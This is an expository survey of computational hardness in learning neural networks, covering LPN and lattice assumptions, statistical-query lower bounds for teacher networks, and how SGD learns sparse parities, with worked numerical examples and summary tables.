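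Suppose a learner is equivariant under every invertible linear map and can learn this one network on every input distribution. Any other network of the same form, with linearly independent weights, is the original network applied to Mx for some invertible matrix M. The learner succeeds on the original network with inputs Mx, so by equivariance it also succeeds on the other network with inputs x. It can therefore learn every such network on every distribution. These networks can express intersections of halfspaces, which are functions that output yes when all of n linear inequalities hold. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had shown that learning these intersections is hard if no fast algorithm can certify that certain random logical formulas have no solution. Shamir points out that a lattice assumption used by Klivans and Sherstov gives a similar result for somewhat larger networks.

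SGD from Gaussian weights is equivariant under rotations, but stretching the inputs changes the course of training. Shamir therefore whitens the data first, applying the linear map that gives all directions the same variance and removes correlations. Two data sets that differ by an invertible linear map differ only by a rotation after whitening, so whitening followed by SGD has the symmetry the proof needs. He notes that whitening is a common preprocessing step and that methods such as batch normalisation approximate it, but the theorem does not cover approximate whitening.

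Abbe and Boix-Adserà's result needs no preprocessing because plain SGD is already symmetric under sign flips, which keep uniform inputs uniform. Their input distribution is simple and fixed in advance, whereas Shamir's theorem guarantees only that a hard input distribution exists for each target. But Shamir's labels are noiseless, and his target is a small ReLU network, which is much closer to what people hope to learn than a sum modulo 8.

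### Attacks on LPN as of December 2026

The standard general attack when samples are plentiful is still the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, which cancels one block of bits at a time by adding pairs of samples that agree on that block. For 500 bits and p = 0.1, seven blocks of about 72 bits are a reasonable choice. Six rounds leave sums of 64 samples that involve only the last block. Each sum has the right label with probability about 0.0000003 above one half, and about 10¹⁵ sums are enough to detect this bias. Most of the work is finding pairs that agree on 72 bits, which takes lists of about 2⁷², or 5 × 10²¹, samples.

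In 2005 Lyubashevsky reduced the number of samples needed to d^(1+ε), for any ε above zero, but the running time rises to 2^O(d/log log d). Both running times are subexponential but far from polynomial.

Lower flip rates favour the simpler attack of picking d samples and hoping that all are correct. At a rate of 1/√d, this takes about e^√d attempts. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), LPN is widely conjectured to be hard even at this rate, and a bolder conjecture extends this to rates of order log²d/d. There the attack needs only d to a power of order log d attempts, and lowering the rate by another factor of log d would make it polynomial. The theorem on the modulo-8 sum requires hardness only at much higher flip rates, where the known attacks are much slower for large d.

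Several AI-assisted results in 2026 concerned related problems. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a substantial weakening of the signature scheme HAWK and a new attack on a shortened version of the cipher AES. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the long-standing conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's version, *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), comes with a computer-checked proof. The 3-SAT algorithms have no practical use at present. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

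Attacks have made more progress against learning with errors (LWE), which underlies much lattice cryptography, than against any other relative of LPN. LWE has the same form as LPN, but the equations are modulo a larger number q and the errors are small numbers close to zero (*Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise*, 2026). *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, derives a subexponential attack on some structured versions of LWE from the 3-SAT work. Then in November Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in time n^(O(log n)).

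CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that using that attack against current standards would take far more resources than the best earlier attacks. Anthropic reported no faster classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no faster quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also concludes that lattice-based cryptography is not broken.

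None of these results is an attack on LPN, and the 3-SAT algorithms do not transfer to it in any obvious way. Smart's derivation relies on structure in the equations that keeps the encoding short. The equations in plain LPN are random and each involves about half of the d unknown bits, so writing d of them as a logical formula takes on the order of d² variables. The new algorithms reduce the exponent only by a slowly growing factor, which leaves it much larger than d, the exponent for checking every subset. A less direct method might do better.

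The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not contradict the LPN assumption, which requires only that no polynomial-time attack exists. But it weakens the usual argument for the assumption, which is that many people have tried to break LPN for decades and failed, because the same was true of the Exponential Time Hypothesis until October.

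## Labels produced by another small network

People rarely train networks to compute parities or sums modulo 8, and lower bounds for those targets leave open whether gradient training also struggles with functions that networks compute easily. To study this, theorists label the inputs with a small "teacher" network whose weights are unknown to the learner. The inputs are usually Gaussian, with d independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. A good solution exists, because a network with the teacher's weights would be one, and a number of samples polynomial in the teacher's size is enough in principle to find one. Whether any fast algorithm can do so depends on the teacher's depth, the signs of its output weights and the noise in the labels.

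### Waves and polynomials

In *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) built teachers with one hidden layer that sum an unknown subset of the inputs and apply a wave-shaped function to the sum. About s√d sigmoids (smooth steps from 0 to 1) are enough to build the wave, where s is the steepness of each step. If two subsets differ in many inputs, the inputs that belong to only one of them shift the wave by many periods, so the two targets are almost uncorrelated. The paper proves that SQ learners need a number of queries exponential in d.

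That bound assumes that each query changes gradually with the label and that each answer may be as inaccurate as an average over roughly s²d samples. With s = 1 and d = 100 inputs, that is on the order of 100 samples, so the theorem does not limit gradient descent with large batches.

Vempala and Wilmes (2019), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved an upper bound on the width, samples and steps needed when inputs are uniform on the unit sphere. They fix random first-layer weights and train only the output weights, using the same samples at every step. For sigmoid neurons and an odd target, training gets within ε of the error of the best polynomial of degree k. The width and the number of samples are both d^O(k) times a power of 1/ε, and the number of steps is d^O(k)·log(1/ε). They split the remaining error into spherical harmonics and show that each step shrinks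 the low-degree parts much faster than the high-degree ones.

For a teacher made of sigmoids without biases, the exponent of d in the bound is of order b·log(ab/ε), where b is the length of the longest hidden weight vector and a is the total size of the output weights. The bound is polynomial in d when a, b and ε are constants. But it assumes inputs of length 1, and Gaussian inputs have length about √d, so unit weight vectors correspond to b ≈ √d after rescaling and the bound is no longer polynomial.

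Vempala and Wilmes also found families of degree-k polynomials that take d^Ω(k) queries to learn, although on the order of k·log d samples would identify the target. When k is large enough to make the number of queries superpolynomial, the polynomials no longer have short descriptions, so small teacher networks do not produce them.

### A parity made of neurons

Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, found hard targets that really are small networks, with noiseless labels and Gaussian inputs. Choose a hidden set S of k coordinates and write x_S for those coordinates of the input. The teacher has one neuron for each of the 2^k patterns w of k signs:

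f_S(x) = Σ_w χ(w)·σ(w·x_S/√k),

where χ(w) is the product of the signs in w. Half of the output weights are therefore +1 and half are −1.

For k = 2 and ReLU neurons, the four terms combine to

(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2.

This equals √2 times the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, with a plus sign if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and a minus sign otherwise. In general, f_S is the parity of the signs of the k hidden coordinates, multiplied by a function of their absolute values.

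Flipping the sign of any coordinate in the hidden set S flips the sign of f_S, and flipping a coordinate outside S leaves f_S unchanged. If S and T are different sets, some coordinate belongs to only one of them. Flipping that coordinate reverses the sign of f_S·f_T but leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the correlation between f_S and f_T is exactly zero. The same argument works for every input distribution that is unchanged by flipping the sign of any single coordinate.

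The sign pattern also makes f_S uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below k. When σ is expanded in powers of w·x_S, each term contains a product of some of the signs in w. Summing that term against χ(w) gives zero unless each of the k signs appears an odd number of times, which requires degree at least k. For the same reason, k must be even for ReLU neurons and odd for sigmoids, since otherwise the whole sum is zero.

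The lower bound then follows as it did for parities. With 100 inputs and k = 10, the teacher has 1,024 neurons and there are 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets. If the targets have mean square 1, a correlational query with tolerance 0.001 rules out at most a million sets, so ruling out half of them takes at least 8.7 million queries. The alignment bound of Abbe and Boix-Adserà also applies, because shuffling the coordinates turns any f_S into any other. By that bound, noisy gradient descent from symmetric starting weights with s/(ηR) = 0.001 needs about 17 million steps for an even chance of noticeably beating the zero predictor.

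In the general theorem, learning a teacher with M neurons requires d to a power of order log M correlational queries, even when the tolerance is as small as one over such a power. If M is polynomial in d, this number exceeds every polynomial in d but is far from exponential. Goel and colleagues also had to show that the targets are not negligibly small. The targets' typical size is at least e^(−ck) for some constant c, which is one over a polynomial in M.

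*Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) independently proved a stronger bound of d^Ω(M) for teachers with M neurons and output weights of both signs. Despite the paper's title, the bound for real-valued labels applies only to correlational queries.

### What general queries can do with real-valued labels

Gradient descent on the squared loss makes only correlational queries, so these bounds apply to it whatever model it trains. A learner that can transform the label escapes them. For the ReLU teachers above, doubling the input doubles f_S, and a short calculation with Gaussian moments then gives

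E[y²(x_i² − 1)] = (2/k)·E[y²] if i belongs to S, and 0 otherwise.

One query per coordinate, clipped to keep it bounded, therefore reveals the hidden set, so 100 inputs require 100 queries instead of millions. Goel and colleagues give another example, products of Hermite polynomials, which are a standard family of mutually uncorrelated polynomials for Gaussian inputs. These products also produce a large correlational bound, yet general SQ algorithms learn them quickly.

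Squaring the label reveals nothing if it is always +1 or −1. Goel and colleagues therefore also studied classification, where the label is random and its mean given x is f_S(x) passed through an odd squashing function such as tanh. The targets remain uncorrelated after squashing, and for two-valued labels general queries are no stronger than correlational ones. This gives a full SQ bound, again with d raised to a power of order log M. The bound covers gradient descent on any loss that is quick to compute, even if the learner only needs to guess the label slightly better than chance.

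The experiments used networks with 14 inputs. One teacher had 128 tanh neurons, and its student had 640 tanh neurons and trained on 6,000 samples. The student fitted the training data almost perfectly but did badly on new data, whether or not the labels were converted to ±1. ReLU networks behaved similarly. With 14 inputs there are only 3,432 possible hidden sets, too few for the theorem to give a meaningful limit, so the experiments show that ordinary training can fail on problems much smaller than those the proof covers.

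Vempala and Wilmes pointed out a more drastic trick that noise-free real labels allow. If any two functions in a finite family agree with probability zero on a random input, one labelled example identifies the target. A learner can therefore number the functions and, for each binary digit, query whether the function consistent with (x, y) has a 1 in that digit of its number. The true average is exactly 0 or 1, so even a crude answer reveals the digit. The sigmoid version of the hidden-set family has 1.9 × 10¹² members for 100 inputs and k = 9, so 41 queries identify the target.

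Evaluating such a query may require searching the whole family, but SQ lower bounds count queries and ignore the computation needed to evaluate them, so no superpolynomial SQ bound can hold for a family of this kind. The trick fails when labels are noisy, or when queries must be correlational or change gradually with the label. For some years, researchers therefore usually thought that full SQ bounds for real-valued networks required noise.

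### Two hidden layers without noise

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, got around the obstacle by constructing networks that agree with one another on a substantial fraction of inputs. They embed a Boolean problem, such as parity, in the signs of a Gaussian input.

A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot compute signs exactly. Daniely and Vardi had solved this problem in 2021 with two small components. One is a ramp that equals the correct bit (0 or 1) except when a coordinate lies within δ of zero. The other is a detector that equals 1 within δ of zero, falls to 0 at a distance of 2δ, and stays at 0 beyond that. The network computes

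max(0, f(ramps) − sum of the detectors),

where f is the Boolean function, with values between 0 and 1. Whenever a ramp gives a wrong bit, its detector pushes the output to zero.

Let δ = 0.1 and let f be the parity of the first two bits. The input (0.8, −1.3, 0.4) has bits 1, 0, 1 and label 1. If the third coordinate is 0.15 instead, its detector outputs 0.5 and the label is 0.5. If the coordinate is 0.05, the label is 0 regardless of the parity.

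Anyone with samples of the Boolean problem can produce these labels without knowing f. They draw a random Gaussian magnitude for each coordinate, give it the sign determined by the corresponding bit, and subtract the detectors' outputs from the Boolean label. A learner for the Gaussian networks would therefore also solve the Boolean problem. The same construction turns each statistical query about the Gaussian samples into one about the Boolean samples.

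Daniely and Vardi's method adds two hidden layers to the network for f. Parity takes one hidden layer on bits, so this gives hard networks with three hidden layers. Chen and colleagues use one fewer layer by exploiting the fact that parity depends only on a count, which takes few values. They replace the outer ReLU with a combination of terms that cancel when any detector outputs 1, similar to an inclusion–exclusion formula. The full formula would have about 2^d terms. They truncate it to d^Θ(m) terms, where m grows slowly with d, because more than m detectors almost never output 1 at once.

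The truncated network is still slightly larger than polynomial in d, so the proof adds irrelevant inputs until the network's size is polynomial in the new number of inputs. The exponential bound for parity remains superpolynomial after this padding. The theorem is unconditional and covers all bounded statistical queries when the goal is a squared error of one over some polynomial. The digit-by-digit trick fails because two hidden parities produce the same label on at least half of all inputs.

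### Cryptographic versions

Gaussian elimination can still learn the networks that hide parities. A learner can keep only the inputs where the last coordinate's detector outputs a value between 1/(2d) and 1/d and every other detector outputs 0. On these inputs the label is the parity (0 or 1) times the last detector's output, so dividing by that output gives noiseless parity samples. Such inputs are rare, but the learner can collect enough of them from a number of samples polynomial in the network's size. For this reason, Chen and colleagues call the parity version of their bound "somewhat unconvincing" and give a second proof based on the learning with rounding (LWR) problem.

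In LWR, w is a hidden list of whole numbers modulo q, and the label of an input x is w·x modulo q, rounded to one of p coarser levels. With q = 16 and p = 4, for example, the values 7, 8 and 9 all give the same label. The labels have no random noise, but Gaussian elimination fails because of the rounding. Chen and colleagues prove the exponential SQ bound for LWR without assumptions. They also show that any polynomial-time algorithm, SQ or not, that learns networks with two hidden layers from Gaussian inputs could be used to solve LWR in slightly more than polynomial time.

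Several proposed encryption schemes rely on variants of LWR. The evidence that LWR is hard is weaker than the evidence for learning with errors (LWE), because the known reductions from LWE limit the number of samples relative to q, while a learner may use any polynomial number. The assumption that LWR is hard also implies that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn from uniformly random bits.

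Older results required less natural inputs or deeper networks. Klivans and Sherstov showed in 2009 that learning networks with one hidden layer is as hard as breaking certain public-key encryption schemes, but their inputs encode encrypted messages. Daniely and Vardi showed hardness for Gaussian inputs, but for networks with three hidden layers. Their result relies on an assumption about local pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a much longer one that looks random, with each output bit depending on only a few input bits.

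Chen and colleagues prove that networks of some constant depth remain hard to learn even when the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels, if LWE is hard or a standard assumption about discrete logarithms holds. For networks with one hidden layer, however, choosing the inputs makes learning possible in polynomial time.

### One hidden layer with a little noise

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) shows that even networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn when the labels contain Gaussian noise, including noise as small as one over any chosen polynomial in d. No polynomial-time algorithm can do even slightly better than a constant predictor in this setting, assuming that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm can estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a polynomial factor.

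The teacher computes a triangle wave along a hidden direction. The proof requires about 2√d periods per unit of distance, and almost all inputs fall within a few units of zero along that direction, so a width slightly above √(d log d) is enough. For d = 100, the wave has 20 periods per unit. All but about 6 inputs in 100,000 fall within 4 units of zero, so the wave needs 160 periods with two bends each, or roughly 320 neurons. The neurons need biases so that each can bend at a different place.

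In an earlier result by Song, Zadik and Bruna, an adversary could choose the small errors in the labels. Li and colleagues add Gaussian noise to such labels until the total error is close to Gaussian. They note that an algorithm that works only when the noise is exponentially small may still exist.

Even a single neuron is hard to learn if the errors in the labels can be arbitrary. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients (2020)* shows that an algorithm that always finds a nearly best-fitting neuron could be used to learn a network with one hidden layer, by repeatedly fitting a neuron to what the current predictor gets wrong.

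### Positive output weights

The hard teachers with one hidden layer rely on cancellation between neurons whose output weights have opposite signs. This cancellation is impossible in teachers with only positive output weights and no biases. In 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for these teachers with up to about √(log d) neurons. Before that, no such algorithm was known even for three neurons. Later algorithms removed the limit on width but took time that was quasi-polynomial in the width or exponential in 1/ε.

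In October 2026, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, settled the question with an algorithm whose samples and running time are polynomial in d, the width M and 1/ε. After subtracting the linear part of the labels, the target becomes

½(β₁|w₁·x| + … + β_M|w_M·x|), with every β_i ≥ 0.

Averages of the label times Hermite polynomials of degree 2p + 2 then give, for any chosen direction u, the matrix

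Σ_i β_i |w_i·u|^(2p) w_i w_iᵀ.

A random u usually lies closer to some w_i than to others, and raising |w_i·u| to the power 2p magnifies the difference. If |w₁·u| is 0.2 and |w₂·u| is 0.1, setting p = 5 gives the first neuron 1,024 times the weight of the second. The matrix's leading eigenvector then points roughly along w₁. In the sign-pattern teachers, the corresponding sums are exactly zero at every degree below k.

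The method requires a power p of order log(M/ε), and estimating the matrix with ordinary random directions would take more than polynomially many samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead use random vectors with complex entries, for which the sampling errors grow much more slowly. They then refine the directions in rounds. Each round shrinks the remaining angles by a constant factor and discards spurious candidates. Finally, they fit the β's by least squares.

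In the same month, Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, gave polynomial-time algorithms for the same class. These algorithms allow any label noise with mean zero and bounded variance. If no positive network matches the average labels exactly, the guarantee weakens by a factor of about M³ times logarithmic factors.

These are specialised algorithms, and neither paper analyses the training of an ordinary network. But Diakonikolas and colleagues note that their algorithm can run on correlational queries alone, so the correlational bounds rule out extending it directly to output weights of both signs. For those weights, the fastest known algorithm that learns from random samples takes time (dM/ε)^O(M). It is still unknown whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists when the labels are noise-free and the network has no biases.

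| Teacher | Inputs | Labels | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Gaussian | exact | polynomial time |
| One neuron | Gaussian | arbitrary errors | SQ-hard to match the best neuron |
| One hidden layer, positive output weights, no biases | Gaussian | exact, or noise with mean zero | polynomial time |
| One hidden layer, mixed signs, no biases | Gaussian | exact | hard for correlational queries, otherwise open |
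| One hidden layer, mixed signs, no biases | Gaussian | random ±1 | SQ-hard |
| One hidden layer, mixed signs, biases | Gaussian | slight Gaussian noise | hard if lattice problems are |
| Two hidden layers | Gaussian | exact | SQ-hard, and hard for every algorithm if LWR is |
| Three hidden layers | Gaussian | exact | also hard if local pseudorandom generators exist |
| One hidden layer | uniform bits | exact | hard if LWR is |

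## Parity of a few bits among many

The hard families of parities and teacher networks involve hidden sets that grow with the input. When the number k of relevant bits stays fixed, ordinary networks learn the parity in time polynomial in the input dimension d, but how large a power of d they need is still open. About k log d samples are enough in principle, while one-pass SGD uses roughly d^(k−1).

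For k = 3 relevant bits out of d = 50, there are 19,600 candidate sets. Identifying the right one takes about 14.3 bits of information, so a learner needs at least 15 samples. With 25 samples, the expected number of wrong candidates that fit every label is about 0.0006. By comparison, d^(k−1) is 2,500 samples, a hundred times as many as 25, before constants and logarithmic factors.

A computer can check all 19,600 ways to choose three relevant bits out of 50 almost instantly, so this small case matters only as a model of larger ones. With ten relevant bits out of 1,000, there are about 10²³ candidates. If the labels are clean, Gaussian elimination finds the relevant bits without this search. If the labels have even a little noise, researchers generally believe that every algorithm needs time that grows as d to a power proportional to k, where d is the total number of bits and k is the number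 of relevant ones.

The figure d^(k−1) is consistent with the statistical-query bound, which requires the number of queries divided by τ² to be of order d^k. A network whose width does not depend on d makes on the order of d queries per step. If it takes few steps, then 1/τ², which stands in for the number of samples, must be of order d^(k−1).

### The signal in the first gradient

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* how gradient descent can find the relevant bits with about this much computation. For a single ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1, trained on the correlation loss −y·f(x), the derivative of the loss with respect to weight i is minus the average of y·xᵢ over the inputs that switch the neuron on.

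The label y is the product of the k relevant bits. If bit i is one of them, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels it and leaves a parity of k−1 bits. Otherwise the product is a parity of k+1 bits. Each gradient entry is therefore a Fourier coefficient of the neuron's on–off function, of degree k−1 for relevant bits and k+1 for the rest. For a threshold on a sum of d bits, these coefficients shrink by a factor of about √d with each extra degree. Relevant entries have size about d^(−(k−1)/2), and the others are about d times smaller. Barak and colleagues call this difference the Fourier gap. Detecting the relevant entries takes about d^(k−1) samples.

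With 50 bits, k = 3 and a neuron that switches on when the sum of the bits is at least 8, the gradient entries for the relevant bits have size 0.0050 and the others 0.0002. Averaging over b samples leaves a random error of about 0.4/√b, which is as large as the relevant entries at roughly 6,600 samples. Reliably telling the relevant entries from the others across all 50 bits, using only this neuron, would take dozens of times more samples. The figure of 2,500 therefore shows how the number of samples scales but omits a large constant factor.

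Barak and colleagues proved that this idea works for two-layer ReLU networks with initial weights of ±1, when the number k of relevant bits among the d input bits is even. The width depends only on k and the target error, up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses batches of about d^k samples and up to about d steps, for a total of up to about d^(k+1) samples, which is well above the estimate from the Fourier gap.

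### Progress behind a flat loss curve

The experiments in the same paper covered far more settings than the theorem. They used 10, 20 or 30 input bits, of which two, three or four were relevant, with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three starting distributions, three losses and 15 network configurations, including one with a single sine-wave neuron. In every combination, SGD with at least one of the learning rates reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test samples within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. Transformers and networks of the minimum possible width were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16.

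In nearly all of these runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose sharply. Several observations count against a random search that eventually hits the answer, although the curves look like one. A random search would sometimes succeed early, yet none of a million runs did. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even with different samples. The number of steps also depended on k, although nothing in the starting weights favours functions of few bits.

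Barak and colleagues could follow the weights exactly in a simplified network. It splits the input into k blocks, computes one weighted sum per block and multiplies the sums, and the parity has one relevant bit in each block. Suppose k = 3 and all weights start at 1. The population gradient on every irrelevant weight is zero, while the three relevant weights share a value a that obeys

da/dt = a².

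1/a falls at a constant rate. The relevant weights double in half the time they would take to become infinite, and quadruple in three quarters of it. With 101 bits per block, accuracy stays below 51 per cent until a reaches 4, and becomes perfect when a passes 100. The network therefore stays near chance for about 76 per cent of the run, although its relevant weights grow throughout. As d increases, that share tends to 1.

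In ordinary networks, the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value gave a similar signal. It rose steadily on parity data while the loss was flat, and it behaved differently when the labels were noise.

### Trading samples for width and luck

Extra neurons might replace some of the samples. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, wrote the statistical-query bound as a trade-off between four resources. To learn every parity of k bits with probability δ, a network with P weights, trained for T steps on gradients accurate to within τ, needs

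P·T/τ² > ½·δ·(number of candidate sets).

For three bits out of 50, the right-hand side is at most 9,800. A network of 10,000 weights exceeds that in one step, so the bound is uninformative at that size. For six bits out of 1,000, there are 1.4 × 10¹⁵ candidates. With a million weights and 100,000 steps, near-certain success requires 1/τ² to be at least about 6,800, and a one per cent chance of success requires a hundredth of that.

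They also gave a way for wider networks to learn from fewer samples. Each neuron starts with s randomly chosen weights equal to 1 and the rest 0. A neuron whose s bits include all the relevant ones has a much larger Fourier gap, because the gap depends on s instead of d. With three relevant bits out of 50 and s = 10, about one neuron in 163 qualifies, and 750 neurons give a 99 per cent chance of at least one. Such a neuron has a signal about five times stronger than one connected to all 50 bits, so it needs about 25 times fewer samples.

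The theorem, again for even k, requires a width of about (d/s)^k and about s^(k−1)·d² samples, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on k. If s is proportional to d, this gives the same d^(k+1) samples as the earlier result. If s is constant, about d² samples are enough, but the width grows like d^k. The factor d² comes from the analysis, and Edelman and colleagues say that truncating the gradients would remove it. Extra width cannot reduce the number of samples in this way if the weights stay close to their starting values, because any learner with fixed features needs at least about d^k samples.

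Edelman and colleagues ran about 200,000 training runs on two-layer networks, varying the width from 10 to 100,000 and the size of the data set from 100 to a million, and reusing the data during training. Wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer samples and in fewer steps, even though they had more capacity to memorise. Starting each neuron with only two non-zero weights worked best. Near the smallest workable data sets, networks fitted the training data long before they predicted new inputs correctly, a delay known as grokking. More data sometimes made success less likely, but this effect disappeared at large widths.

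### Sign SGD and the d^k query count

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, lowered the number of samples proven to be enough from d^(k+1) to d^(k−1), up to logarithms. They used sign SGD, which moves each weight by a fixed amount η in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry, or leaves it in place if the entry is below a threshold. Each step also multiplies all first-layer weights by 1 − η. The network has two layers, and its neurons raise their weighted sum to the power k. The first-layer weights start at ±1, and the output weights are random signs that stay fixed.

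With this activation, the population gradient is exactly zero for irrelevant weights. For a relevant weight, its size at the start is k!. In a neuron whose output sign equals the product of its relevant weights' signs, the push on those weights exactly cancels the shrinkage, and they stay at ±1. In all other neurons the relevant weights shrink, as do irrelevant weights everywhere. After about (k+1)·ln(d)/η steps, or 156 steps for 50 bits with k = 3 and η = 0.1, almost nothing else is left. For k = 2, what remains is a multiple of

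(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂,

which is the parity.

Sampling noise determines the batch size. With d = 50 bits and k = 3, the signal at the start is 6, and a single sample's gradient entry has a standard deviation of about 260. Averaging about 1,850 samples, close to d², reduces the error to the size of the signal. The proof requires a few million samples in the first step, because every entry must fall on the correct side of a threshold set at a tenth of the signal.

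Each sample gives one gradient entry per weight, and the number of weights grows in proportion to d because the width depends only on k. The total is therefore about d·d^(k−1) = d^k gradient entries, the same power of d as in the statistical-query bound. Kou and colleagues compare this with a method by Suzuki and others that needs only about d samples but exponentially many neurons and steps.

| Method | Samples | Width | Steps |
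|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every candidate | k log d | none | about d^k checks |
| SGD, weights of ±1 (Barak and colleagues) | d^(k+1) | independent of d | d |
| Gradient descent, s non-zero weights per neuron (Edelman and colleagues) | s^(k−1)·d² | (d/s)^k | independent of d |
| Sign SGD (Kou and colleagues) | d^(k−1) | independent of d | log d |
| Suzuki and others | d | exponential in d | exponential in d |

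The entries omit constants, and all but the first also omit logarithmic factors in the samples.

The experiments were small. Accuracy was 99.7 per cent for two relevant bits out of 8, 97.8 per cent for three out of 16, and 96.9 per cent for four out of 20. The three-bit runs used batches of 256 samples, which is d² for d = 16. At that batch size, the sampling error in a gradient entry is about 5 at the start of training, while the signal is 6. Training therefore succeeded with much noisier gradients than the proof allows.

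The method is tailored to the problem. The power in the activation must equal k, so the designer must know the number of relevant bits. Taking the sign of each entry works only because the relevant features lie along the input coordinates, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

### Different neurons, or just more of them

A thousand copies of one neuron provide no more information about the target than a single copy. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (October 2026) replaced the number of neurons with an effective width R, roughly the number of independent functions needed to approximate everything the neurons compute.

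One lower bound applies to learners that leave their first-layer weights unchanged when every gradient entry comes back as zero. If the width R is too small, an oracle with tolerance τ can answer zero to every query for at least two different targets, so the first-layer weights never change. For parities, the critical width is about d^(k−1)·τ², up to logarithms, when neurons are counted by the absolute values of their weights. Without that restriction, the proved bound is weaker by a factor of d. Once the relevant bits are known, about k neurons can compute the parity, so a network may need to be much wider to find the function than to represent it.

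A matching construction starts each neuron with equal weights on a pool of s inputs, much as in the sparse networks of 2023. One round of gradient answers then identifies the relevant bits. If τ² stands for one over the number of samples N, the result becomes

N·R ≈ d^(k−1).

To learn the parity of three bits out of 50, a network with an effective width of 1 needs on the order of 2,500 samples, and one with an effective width of 50 needs about 50.

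Applying this to a whole training run also assumes that information from successive batches adds up while the weights change slowly. Singh and colleagues tested this assumption with k = 3 on inputs of 5, 7, 9 and 11 bits. The effective width, summed over all steps until the network succeeded, grew roughly as d². These inputs are very short, and the experiments measured only an upper estimate of the effective width. With 10 bits, wider networks kept fitting the training data faster, but beyond a certain width they stopped learning to predict new inputs any faster. It is still unknown whether SGD can beat the trade-off by using individual samples, as specially built networks do.

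### Multilayer perceptrons and Transformers

The number of training steps can also be the limit, even when data are plentiful. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) and small Transformers on parities of half the input bits. These parities are not sparse, but with 18 input bits there are 48,620 candidates, similar to the number for parities of three bits out of 50.

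With 10,000 steps and clean labels, the MLP learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The Transformer also learned 16 bits from 8,000 examples, but more data made it worse. At 18 bits, its test accuracy was 76 per cent with 8,000 examples and 50 per cent with 80,000. With 80,000 it also failed to fit the training set. With fresh samples at every step, it failed on anything longer than 10 bits.

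When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the amount of data, the Transformer learned the 18-bit parity perfectly from 80,000 examples. The extra data had slowed optimisation without making the function harder to determine. Theories of one-pass training cannot explain a benefit from repeating examples.

When the labels contained errors, the Transformer did better, while the MLP tended to memorise the wrong labels. The MLP was better at long parities with few errors. Paren describes these as tendencies under his settings. The Transformer had about 35 times as many weights, the two networks used different learning rates and regularisation, and both used versions of the Adam optimiser. A theoretical result by Han and Ghoshdastidar suggests that attention finds the relevant bits more efficiently than an MLP of the same size, but in these experiments the MLP used less computation.

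### Staircases and leaps

A parity is the hardest kind of function of k bits because no smaller group of its bits is informative. Extra terms can change this completely. Compare two targets that depend on the same four unknown bits:

- easy: x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄
- hard: x₁x₂x₃x₄

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) attribute the difference to how many new bits SGD has to find at once. For the hard target, the gradient on each relevant weight starts at about d^(−3/2), and finding the bits takes about d³ steps with one fresh sample each. For d = 50 input bits, that is on the order of 125,000 steps.

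For the easy target, the term x₁ gives the first weight a gradient of constant size. Once this weight has grown, the neuron's on-off function depends noticeably on x₁. The gradient on the second weight contains the average of x₁x₂·x₂ times that function. The two factors of x₂ cancel, leaving the correlation between x₁ and the on-off function, which is now of constant size. The second weight then grows, the third follows in the same way, and so on. This takes on the order of d steps in total, or about 50 times a constant.

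The leap of a function measures this. It is the largest number of new bits that any one term adds when the function is written as a sum of parities, ordered to make that number as small as possible. The easy target has leap 1 and the hard one has leap 4. For x₁ + x₂ + x₂x₃x₄ the leap is 2, since the last term adds two new bits. For x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄ it is 3.

Adding a single intermediate term to the target can greatly reduce the number of training steps needed. The parity of 14 bits has leap 14. Adding the parity of seven of those bits lowers the leap to 7 and the expected number of steps from d^13 to d^6.

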